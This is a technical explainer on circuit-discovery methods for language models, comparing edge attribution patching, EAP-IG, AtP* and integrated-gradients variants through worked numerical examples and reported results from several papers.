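Syed and colleagues also found concave curves for two more outliers. All of these edges start at the embedding. Syed and colleagues suggest that the curves bend because a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. If they are right, the same concern applies to methods that blend input embeddings, including EAP-IG. But the evidence comes from a few edges in a four-layer model without MLPs, so it cannot show how much curvature MLPs add.

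On Docstring, running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges recovered the published circuit better than EAP alone. ACDC can remove edges that EAP overestimated, but it cannot restore edges that EAP discarded.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives of attribution patching in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored nodes rather than edges and treated each attention head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate node. Their improved method, AtP*, corrects two kinds of error, one of which comes from attention.

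An attention head scores each key against its query, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose a key's score is 6 relative to the rest, so its weight is 0.998. If corruption lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 44 times too small. A head that attends almost entirely to one token can therefore look as if its query and keys hardly matter.

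AtP* avoids this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on:

corrected score = Σ (patched weight − clean weight) × gradient of the loss at that weight

The sum runs over the positions the head can attend to. For a query, the program combines the corrupted query with the clean keys and applies softmax again. For a key, it reapplies softmax for every later query that can attend to the key. In the example, if the gradient at the key's weight is −2 and the other weights do not affect the loss, the corrected score is 1.76, while the ordinary score is 0.04. PEAP also recomputes a head's output before using a gradient, so it has the same protection.

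Computing this separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that changing one key doesn't change the ratios between the other attention weights. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt pair about which country a city is in, many of the worst false negatives in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys whose attention weights changed strongly under patching. Recomputing the softmax removed most of them.

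For edges, the repair costs more. A query node has only one corrupted value per prompt, but each edge into the query changes it by a different amount, so the program has to recompute the softmax for every edge. According to the formula Kramár and colleagues derive, the matrix product for edges into queries and keys becomes more expensive by a factor of

min( (T + 1)/2 , d · (1 + (T + 1)/(2D)) )

where T is the number of tokens, d the length of a key vector and D the length of a vector in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 64 and D is 768, so the factor is 8 for a prompt of 15 tokens and about 106 for one of 1,000. In larger models this becomes a serious cost. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, even the ordinary matrix product takes more computation than obtaining all the differences and gradients that go into it.

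MLPs can saturate too, and the edge version of AtP* treats them similarly. It uses a linear estimate up to the MLP's nonlinear function, computes that function exactly, and then multiplies the result by the gradient. If each MLP is a single node, this adds substantial computation for short prompts but little for long ones.

Both repairs cover only the first nonlinear step after the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, which a local correction leaves out.

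### Effects that cancel

AtP* also addresses cancellation. A node can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the two effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

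The repair, GradDrop, computes the score once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every path that passes through the layer. In a model with L layers, it combines the results as

GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |score with layer l dropped|, summed over all L layers

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer removes its effect. Suppose the node in the example belongs to a model with 24 layers and its indirect effect passes through only one of them. Dropping that layer gives a score of 5, dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The GradDrop score is (5 + 0 + 1.1) / 23, or about 0.27. This is still too low, but it is more than five times the original estimate, which may be enough for a researcher to notice the node.

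For a model with L layers, GradDrop needs no extra forward passes but L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total for a 12-layer model rises from about 4 forward passes to 28, or to 17 with reuse.

The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is mixed. Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each node's direct effect by the size of its total effect, since a high ratio indicates that the direct and indirect effects cancel. Of the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected on one prompt pair, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain it, although two indirect effects might have cancelled each other.

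Cancellation also depends strongly on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons. Plain attribution patching found the important nodes with less compute than the other approximations they tested, so GradDrop and the softmax correction address a minority of nodes.

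Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the edge version of AtP*. It would multiply the compute needed for most of the matrix product by about L/2, and they argue that the scores of the edges leaving a node can already reveal effects that cancel. This only partly solves the problem for EAP, because the score of an edge into node v still uses the combined gradient of everything v affects. That edge can score close to zero while the edges out of v score highly, which would leave v in the circuit without an input it needs. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* only on nodes, so their work doesn't show how much the edge version would improve circuits.

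AtP* can still miss nodes, so it comes with a statistical check. The check patches random subsets of the nodes outside the top of the ranking and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given node with that of subsets that do not. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any node that the ranking missed. The limit depends on the effect of patching several nodes together being roughly the sum of their separate effects.

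### When exact scores still give the wrong circuit

The same assumption causes trouble when researchers turn scores into a circuit, even if every score is exact. EAP scores each edge with all the others clean, but the faithfulness test for a circuit with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges corrupts the other 32,166 at once. For two edges a and b,

effect of corrupting both = effect of a + effect of b + interaction of a and b

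Suppose two edges each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is the larger of the two values. Corrupting either edge alone leaves the metric at 1, so each edge has an effect of 0. Corrupting both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is −1. Any method that ranks edges by their individual effects would put both at the bottom, and a small circuit without them would fail. If the metric is instead the product of the two values, corrupting either edge or both has an effect of −1. The individual effects then add up to twice the joint effect, but the ranking correctly puts both edges at the top.

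Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a version of this equation for any set of components, with an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, so measuring even the pairwise terms one by one is impractical. Zhang and Wang note that these terms affect the performance of a whole circuit but that a ranking of individual components omits them.

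Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how much each head's effect depends on the rest of the model by corrupting the head in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. If the effect did not depend on the rest of the model, the two measurements would agree. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. They used exact activation patching throughout, so gradient error did not cause the disagreement.

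The disagreement matters for circuits because a component in a small circuit works in mostly corrupted surroundings, while EAP scores it in clean ones. But scoring components in a corrupted run has its own failures. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in such a run, the IOI heads that detect repeated names have effects close to zero, because their influence depends on other heads being active. They also found that corrupting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than corrupting only the 26 heads of the published circuit, so corrupting the other 118 heads after those 26 partly restored the difference.

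Hanna and colleagues' comparison gives an idea of how much each problem matters for whole circuits. They built circuits from EAP scores and from exact patching effects, which have no estimation error. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, the exact circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP's levelled off at about 0.6, so better estimates would clearly help there. On Hypernymy, where the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category like "gems", exact scores did not produce a fully faithful circuit even with 2,000 edges, so more accurate estimates of single-edge effects would not have been enough. EAP-IG with the KL divergence did produce one, although Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that lower performance.

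ACDC partly avoids the problem because it tests each edge with the previously removed edges still corrupted. As it removes more edges, the tests come closer to the conditions in which the final circuit will run. Hanna and colleagues suggest that ACDC may be more accurate than scoring every edge independently, though it takes far more compute.

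## Averaging gradients between the corrupted and the clean input

EAP-IG keeps EAP's formula but replaces the single gradient with an average of several, computed on blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. The averaging comes from integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to identify which image pixels or question words a network's prediction depends on.

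### Integrated gradients

IG compares an input x with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradient along the way:

IG score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Here F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the line. A program approximates it with a Riemann sum, which averages the slope at m evenly spaced points:

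IG score of feature i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, summed over k = 1 to m

Suppose the output is the product pq, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 6. A fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to p is 3α, which averages 1.5, so p gets a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to q is 2α, which averages 1, so q gets 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to 6. Using only the gradient at (2, 3) would give p and q scores of 6 each, and their total of 12 would be twice the actual change.

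With five steps, the sum gives 3.6 for each feature instead of 3, because the points run from α = 0.2 to α = 1 and so are closer to the input on average. Twenty steps give 3.15, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference in output, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in output and to use more steps if the two disagree.

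### Sensitivity and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues chose IG because it satisfies axioms that they think any attribution method should obey. One of these, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A single gradient can violate this axiom, as it did above on the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an example from their paper.

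Completeness is a stronger requirement that the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′). IG satisfies it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes in F along a path add up to the total change. Completeness implies sensitivity, since if x and x′ differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, so completeness alone does not favour a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues also require symmetry, meaning that two features should get equal scores if they are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the baseline and the input. Among single paths, only the straight line guarantees this. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about using IG on hidden layers, arrives at the straight line from a different requirement, that scores behave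 sensibly whichever coordinate axes the researcher uses to describe a layer's activations.

These arguments are weaker than they may look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Reasonable methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers that rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, IG gives all the credit to the first number. Another method, which changes the numbers one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. One commenter on Apollo Research's post doubts that completeness is desirable at all.

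### The EAP-IG score

Hanna and colleagues use the corrupted prompt as the baseline and the clean prompt as the input, but they want scores for edges rather than for input features. They therefore take from IG only the averaged gradient. Let e be the clean prompt's token embeddings and e′ the corrupted prompt's. Blend number k is

blend k = e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

and g_k(v) is the gradient of the loss at the input of node v when the model runs on that blend. The score is

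EAP-IG score of (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) · Σ g_k(v), summed over k = 1 to m

As in EAP, the difference z′(u) − z(u) is the full change in u's output between the two original prompts. The procedure for one pair of prompts is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and on the clean prompt, and store both sets of embeddings and the difference in every node's output.
2. Form blend k by mixing the two embeddings at each token position.
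3. Run the model forward from the blend, compute the loss, and run the backward pass.
4. Add the gradient at each node's input to a running total for that node.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every k from 1 to m, and divide the totals by m.
6. Multiply the matrix of differences by the matrix of averaged gradients, which gives the scores of all edges.

The method mixes only the clean and corrupted input embeddings, and the model computes every later activation from the mixture as usual. Some variants blend the activations themselves instead. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens because the method mixes their embeddings position by position.

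On IOI, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one name, so each blend matches the clean prompt everywhere else. With m = 5, the first blend has 20% of the vector for "John" plus 80% of the vector for "Sally" at the position of the second "John". The next three blends have 40%, 60% and 80% of the "John" vector, and the fifth is the clean prompt.

Each blend in EAP-IG takes about as much computation as three forward passes. With m = 5, the total is about 16 forward passes, 15 for the blends and one for the corrupted prompt. The last blend doubles as the clean run, so the clean prompt needs no separate pass. EAP-IG therefore takes about four times as much computation as EAP, but about 2,000 times less than activation patching.

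### The flat edge with five steps

The edge that EAP missed carried 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric was 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If the edge's value moves in proportion to the blend, five steps take the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The function rises with a slope of 1 at the first two points and is flat at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying by the full difference gives

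(0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8

EAP-IG predicts that corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 0.8. The true fall is 1, and EAP predicts 0. More steps improve the estimate, to 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. With only two steps, EAP-IG still predicts 0, because it takes the slope at 1, the corner, where software normally sets ReLU's slope to 0, and at 2, where the function is flat.

The result also depends on where in each interval the program takes the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also uses five points but numbers them from k = 0 to m − 1, so its sum includes the corrupted prompt and leaves out the clean one. For the flat edge, this version takes the slope at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 and predicts a fall of 1.2 instead of 0.8. With m = 1, it would use the gradient at the corrupted prompt and so would no longer reduce to EAP.

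*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors make a model refuse or comply with requests, takes each gradient at the midpoint of its interval, replacing k/m with (k − 0.5)/m. For smooth functions, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, and the method needs no additional gradients. Suppose the slope is 3α² along the path, so its true average is 1. Using the endpoints of five intervals gives an average of 1.32, while using their midpoints gives 0.99. Doubling the number of steps lowers the error from 0.32 to about 0.16 with endpoints, and from 0.01 to 0.0025 with midpoints.

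### Why EAP-IG is not complete

EAP-IG can be inexact even with a perfect integral, because a node's output need not change in proportion to the blend. Suppose the input is a single number that moves from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. Node u squares it, and the rest of the network squares what u sends to v. At blend α, the edge carries α², and the slope of the metric with respect to the edge is 2α². The average slope is 2/3 and the edge's full difference has size 1, so EAP-IG with a perfect integral predicts a change of 2/3, while corrupting the edge changes the metric by 1.

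The error arises because EAP-IG weights all the gradients equally, although most of u's change takes place near the clean end, where the slope is steepest. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, derived a formula for hidden neurons that avoids this. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation during that step:

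neuron score ≈ Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k − activation at step k − 1), summed over k = 1 to m

In the example, this sum approaches ∫ 2α² × 2α dα = 1 as the number of steps grows. The scores also satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output. An edge version would multiply the two matrices at every step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients first and multiplies once.

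Shrikumar and colleagues also give evidence that averaging gradients, even over many steps, may not predict the effect of changing neurons better than a single gradient does. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for the integral with 10 steps, 255.7 with 100 steps, and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the full difference from baseline. They warn against generalising from this, because they had chosen an output that avoids one source of saturation, the problem averaging is meant to solve.

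EAP-IG is not complete, so researchers also can't use the test that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for checking the number of steps, m. The edge scores may not add up to the change in the metric even when m is large enough. To choose m, researchers have to rerun the method with more steps and see whether the circuit or its faithfulness changes.

### How many steps

Hanna and colleagues tried several values of m, the number of blended inputs over which the gradients are averaged. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG is identical to EAP. Results were unreliable with m = 2, but all the larger values they tried gave similar faithfulness. They chose m = 5, which Li and Subramani also used in 2026.

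Five steps is far fewer than the 20 to 300 that IG usually needs. It may be enough here for two reasons. First, the path is shorter. A black image or an all-zero embedding is very different from a real input, while a corrupted prompt often differs from the clean one by a single token, so the gradient may change less along the path. Second, choosing edges requires less precision than dividing up an output. In the product example, five steps inflated both scores by 20% but left their order unchanged. That error would matter to someone who needs the scores to add up to the change in output, but not to someone who only needs to rank the edges.

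Later work suggests that three steps may be too few in other settings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages gradients while scaling up an adapter, a small set of weights added to a trained model. Its main result, a difference in how similar certain attributions are, was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, 0.31 with four, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with five to seven. Comparing only two and three steps would have wrongly suggested that the result had settled. This path differs from EAP-IG's blend of two prompts, so the numbers do not transfer directly, but they are a good reason to test several values of m on a new problem.

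### Six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and Hypernymy were introduced earlier. In the fifth task, Gender-Bias, the model continues a sentence about a person with a stereotyped occupation, and the metric concerns the choice between "he" and "she". In the sixth, Capital-Country, it must name the country whose capital is given. For each method, they used a greedy search to build circuits of increasing size from the edge scores, then measured each circuit's faithfulness.

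Circuits from EAP-IG were generally more faithful than EAP circuits of the same size. On Capital-Country the gap was at least 0.2. For scale, a gap of 0.2 on IOI would be a logit difference of about 0.75, enough to double the odds of the right name over the wrong one.

On IOI, EAP's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, which corresponds to a logit difference of 2.3, or "Mary" being about 10 times as probable as "John". Exact patching passed 0.8, which corresponds to about 21 times as probable, and the ratio for the whole model is about 45. A circuit at 0.6 therefore still strongly favours the right name, so a test that only checks which name is more probable might not reveal the edges missing because of EAP's weak scores.

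On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP, an edge missing from EAP's unfaithful circuits. Whether a circuit of several hundred edges worked on this task depended on the choice of gradient.

A comparison with earlier circuits would have hidden most of this difference, because both EAP and EAP-IG recovered many of the nodes that researchers had already found with causal interventions.

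Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and EAP-IG again produced more faithful circuits than EAP. The replications did not include exact patching, so they don't show how much room for improvement remains.

A later comparison by other researchers also favours EAP-IG. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) looks for the edges through which a number in a prompt pulls a model's later estimate towards it. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in seven of eight combinations of model and task. Its advantage was clearest in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. On prompts with a low number, EAP's CPR fell from 0.939 in the original Qwen model to 0.862 in the tuned one, and from 0.958 to 0.840 in Llama. EAP-IG's CPR stayed above 0.91 in every tuned model.

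### Where the improvement comes from

Tests by Hanna and colleagues on GPT-2 small only partly support the obvious explanation, that EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching more accurately. EAP-IG's scores correlated strongly with the exact effects (above 0.8), but its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and it was worse than EAP at ranking all the edges. It did better only among the most important edges, roughly the top 50.

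Fifty edges are about 0.15% of the 32,491 in the graph, so they hardly affect a measure that covers every edge. A small example shows how a method can rank edges worse overall and still find a better circuit. Suppose two of ten edges have effects of 10 and 9, and the other eight have tiny effects. One method puts the most important edge last and keeps the other nine in the right order. A second method ranks the top two correctly and reverses the order of the other eight. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, is 0.45 for the first method and −0.02 for the second. But a two-edge circuit built with the second method includes both important edges, while one built with the first lacks the most important edge.

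The subject–verb result fits this pattern, since a single missing edge near the input can disable everything that depends on it. Saturation would also fit the result, because the edges with the largest effects may be the ones whose gradients change most between the two prompts, but this is still a conjecture. Showing it would require tracing the loss along each of the top 50 edges and checking that EAP underestimates those whose curves are flat at the clean end.

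Another possible explanation is that EAP-IG doesn't measure an edge's isolated effect. Blending the embeddings changes the outputs of all nodes at once, whereas activation patching changes one edge and keeps the rest clean. Zhang and Wang describe the result as each edge's contribution along a joint path. Their point concerns a version that blends activations, but it applies equally to blended embeddings. To measure the isolated effect of an attention head with IG, they move only that head's activation and keep all others clean. This recovers the exact patching effect if the steps are fine enough, but each head needs its own series of forward and backward passes. Doing the same for every edge with five steps would take about 15 times as much compute as patching the edges.

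Two small networks show how the joint path changes the scores. In each, two edges carry values a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric in the first network is ab, so the answer needs both edges. In the second it is a + b − ab, so either edge is enough. The table gives the size of the effect each method assigns to either edge, with EAP-IG using many steps.

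| Metric | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab (needs both edges) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a + b − ab (needs either edge) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first network, the slope with respect to a is b, which equals α along the path and averages 0.5. In the second, the slope is 1 − b, which also averages 0.5. EAP matches exact patching in both networks, while EAP-IG doesn't match it in either. But corrupting both edges together changes the metric by 1 in each network, and EAP-IG divides that change equally between them. In the second network, ranking edges by exact effects would discard both, whereas EAP-IG would rank them above edges that do nothing.

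If real models contain many such backups, EAP-IG could find more faithful circuits without estimating single-edge effects any better than EAP does. This explanation is also a conjecture. It would account for Hanna and colleagues' finding that EAP-IG's errors are not consistently smaller, but not for their finding that it agrees better with exact patching on the top edges. The two explanations are compatible, since averaging could both correct saturated edges and give backups some credit in the same model.

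A result from outside language models suggests that the joint path can do more harm than good. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution methods on a visual model whose wiring follows the connections between real neurons, and compares the scores with the measured effect of changing every connection one at a time. When the change replaced a connection's input with its value from a contrasting stimulus, EAP's agreement with the measured effects was 0.813 in one setting and 0.762 in another. IG with 20 midpoint steps reached 0.638 and 0.118. Averaging gradients thus made the estimates of single-connection effects worse, as it did in the two small networks above. This doesn't contradict the results on faithfulness, because *FlyHack* integrates over connection strengths rather than blended token embeddings, and compares the effects of single connections rather than whole circuits.

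Li and Subramani's comparison shows how much the scores depend on the signal that a method multiplies by the activation difference. They scored attention heads and MLPs in five models with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal computed using special rules for passing credit back through each layer. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Low-ranking components could account for much of that disagreement, as in the ten-edge example, but the circuits differed too. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more, by 56% on average.

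## Interpolating inputs or interpolating activations

EAP-IG blends only the token embeddings and lets the model compute every later activation from the blend. Other methods blend the activations inside the model, and the one that needs the least compute averages the gradients on the two original prompts without blending. These methods can give the same edge quite different scores, and the compute they need differs by a factor of about 60, but papers use the name EAP-IG for more than one of them.

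### Four schemes

All four schemes keep the form of the EAP score and change only the gradient:

score of (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (average gradient at the input of v)

Input blending is EAP-IG as Hanna and colleagues defined it.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, blend activations instead. Their nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that often have a meaning people can recognise. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few such directions. To score a node, they run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite the node's activation a with a blend, and take the gradient there:

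blend = α · a(clean) + (1 − α) · a(corrupted), for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient accurately estimated the effects of most nodes but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients over blends made these estimates significantly better. This is consistent with EAP missing the edge from the embedding to the first MLP on subject–verb agreement.

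They average gradients only for nodes, and score edges between features with gradients at the clean values. The edge version comes from Hanna and colleagues, who interpolate the output of the sending node u and average the gradient at the input of the receiving node v.

This scheme is slow because a program can't blend all nodes in the same run. If it overwrote a head in layer 3 and an MLP in layer 5 together, the MLP's output would be fixed whatever the head did, so the head's gradient would leave out every effect that passes through that MLP. The MLP's gradient would also be wrong, because the partly corrupted head would have changed what other components compute.

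Heads in the same layer do not feed into one another, so the program can interpolate their activations at the same time. It works through the model one sublayer at a time, with m forward and backward passes for each. GPT-2 small has 25 sublayers, counting the embedding, 12 layers of heads and 12 MLPs. With m = 5, it needs 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five for interpolating inputs. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, needs 485.

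AutoCircuit, the software that accompanies *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, avoids this cost by blending every node at once. The paper does not discuss the scheme, and the description comes from Hanna and colleagues, who worked it out from the code. At step k, each node sends on

z′(u) + (k/m) · (current output of u − z′(u))

The current output is what u computes in the current run, and because u's input already consists of blends, the blending compounds. In a chain of nodes that each pass on what they receive, a blend of 0.8 leaves 80% of the difference between the prompts after the first node, 64% after the second and 51% after the third. Late nodes end up much closer to their corrupted values than k/m alone would put them. The result is not an exact integral for any single node, because an exact integral would require moving that node evenly between its clean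 and corrupted values while the nodes before it stay clean.

The fourth scheme takes one gradient on each original prompt and averages the two:

average gradient = ½ · (gradient on the clean prompt) + ½ · (gradient on the corrupted prompt)

Nanda suggested this as a baseline to Hanna and colleagues. It needs one more backward pass than EAP. It is the only one of the four schemes that never runs the model on a blend, so it avoids the concern that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input.

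### One example for all schemes

In the small network from earlier, one node squares its input z to output u = z², and the rest of the network squares u to give the loss L = u². The input is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Corrupting u changes the loss from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1.

The difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs is also −1, and the gradient of the loss with respect to u is 2u. Each scheme's score is therefore the negative of its average of 2u. The schemes differ only in the values of u at which they take the gradient.

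EAP uses only the clean value, u = 1, and gives −2. Input blending sets z to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so u takes the values 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. Their mean is 0.44, so the score is −0.88. With more steps, the score approaches −2/3.

Activation blending sets u itself to 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The mean of these values is 0.6, which gives a score of −1.2. The score approaches the true value of −1 as the number of steps grows. Blending all nodes at once sets z to α, so the node computes α². The method then blends this output with 0 again, which gives α³. The score is −0.72 with five steps and approaches −0.5 as the number of steps grows. The two-gradient mean averages the gradients 2 and 0 and gives a score of exactly −1.

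The table also lists the compute each scheme needs on GPT-2 small, measured in forward passes, with a backward pass counting as two. All the blended schemes use five steps and include the clean end of the path.

| Scheme | Score with five steps | Score with many steps | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (clean gradient only) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Blended inputs | −0.88 | −0.67 | 16 |
| Blended activations, one sublayer at a time | −1.2 | −1 | 375 |
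| Blended activations, all nodes at once | −0.72 | −0.5 | 16 |
| Mean of clean and corrupted gradients | −1 | −1 | 6 |

The two-gradient mean gets a perfect score here because the loss is squared. The gradient of a squared loss changes linearly along the path, so the average of its two end values equals its average over the whole path. If the loss were u³, the gradients at the ends would be 3 and 0, and the mean would give −1.5 instead of the correct −1.

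The two-gradient mean does much worse on a loss that is flat at both ends. The function 3u² − 2u³ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, as an attention weight does when a head's attention shifts to a new token. The function's gradient is zero at u = 0 and u = 1, so the two-gradient mean gives a score of 0. With many steps, input blending gives −0.8 and activation blending gives −1, because both also take gradients in the steep middle section.

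### Which end of the path to include

An average over a few steps also depends on which end of the path it includes. Hanna and colleagues number the steps from 1 to m, which includes the clean prompt, while Li and Subramani include the corrupted prompt. In the example, five steps of input blending give −0.88 with the clean end and −0.48 with the corrupted end.

The two averages share every gradient but one, so for any edge the gap between them is

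(1/m) · (z′(u) − z(u)) · (clean gradient − corrupted gradient)

The gap tends to be widest for edges whose gradient changes most between the two prompts, which are also the edges where averaging can help most. The choice may not matter much for whole circuits, because Hanna and colleagues found similar faithfulness from 3 steps to 50, even though the gap becomes about 17 times smaller over that range. It matters more when comparing individual edge scores from two papers.

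Formulas that look alike can include different ends of the path. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, a framework for testing sparse autoencoders, also number the steps from 1 to m, but their path starts at the clean activation, so the sum includes the corrupted end. Marks and colleagues also include the corrupted end. Their ten steps would give −0.9 in the example, but their printed formula sums the gradients without dividing by ten, which would give −9. The missing division doesn't change the ranking, but it would change which nodes pass the fixed threshold that Marks and colleagues use to select nodes.

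If the loss is the KL divergence, the gradient on the clean prompt is zero. Five steps therefore give only four useful gradients if they include the clean end, but can give five if they include the corrupted end instead. The mean of the clean and corrupted gradients is then half the corrupted gradient, so the corrupted prompt's gradient is the only one that affects the ranking.

### Completeness inside the network

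In the example, the difference between the two prompts affects the loss only through u. A complete method would therefore assign the whole change of −1 to the edge out of u, but the input-blending score approaches −2/3 as the number of steps grows.

Integrated gradients guarantee completeness only for quantities that move in a straight line, which are the embeddings when the inputs are blended. The guarantee also holds for the edges that leave the embedding. GPT-2 small has 445 of these edges, and any difference between the prompts has to pass through at least one of them. With enough steps, their EAP-IG scores add up to the full change in loss.

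The 157 edges into the logits also carry everything that reaches the output. But when the embeddings move in a straight line, the activations on these edges may follow curved paths, so the edges' scores need not add up to the change in loss.

To restore completeness, a method has to weight each gradient by how fast the activation is moving at that point. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, reached this result from the input side. They start from the integrated-gradients score of each input feature and use the chain rule to work out how much of it flows through a hidden neuron y. Adding this up over all input features gives the neuron's conductance:

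conductance of y = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα, summed over all features i

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the sum over features collapses. On a straight path, x_i − x′_i is the speed at which feature i moves as α grows. Multiplying it by ∂y/∂x_i and summing over the features gives the speed at which y moves, so

conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

Their step-by-step sum approximates this integral, which amounts to integrated gradients on the hidden layer, taken along the curve that the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. The argument holds for any smooth path, including the adaptive paths of EAP-GP.

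The sum needs many steps to come close to the full change. In the z² example, five steps that include the clean end give −1.26, which is further from −1 than the −0.88 from ordinary input blending. Fifty steps give −1.03. Input blending comes closer at five steps only because including the clean end makes the score too large, which partly cancels the error from equal weighting, which makes it too small.

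Conductance is also limited as a substitute for activation patching. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the scores match the effect of resetting all neurons in a layer, but not the effect of resetting only some of them. In the earlier network whose metric is ab, both edges change in proportion to the blend, so conductance gives each of them 0.5, as EAP-IG does. But corrupting either edge alone changes the metric by 1.

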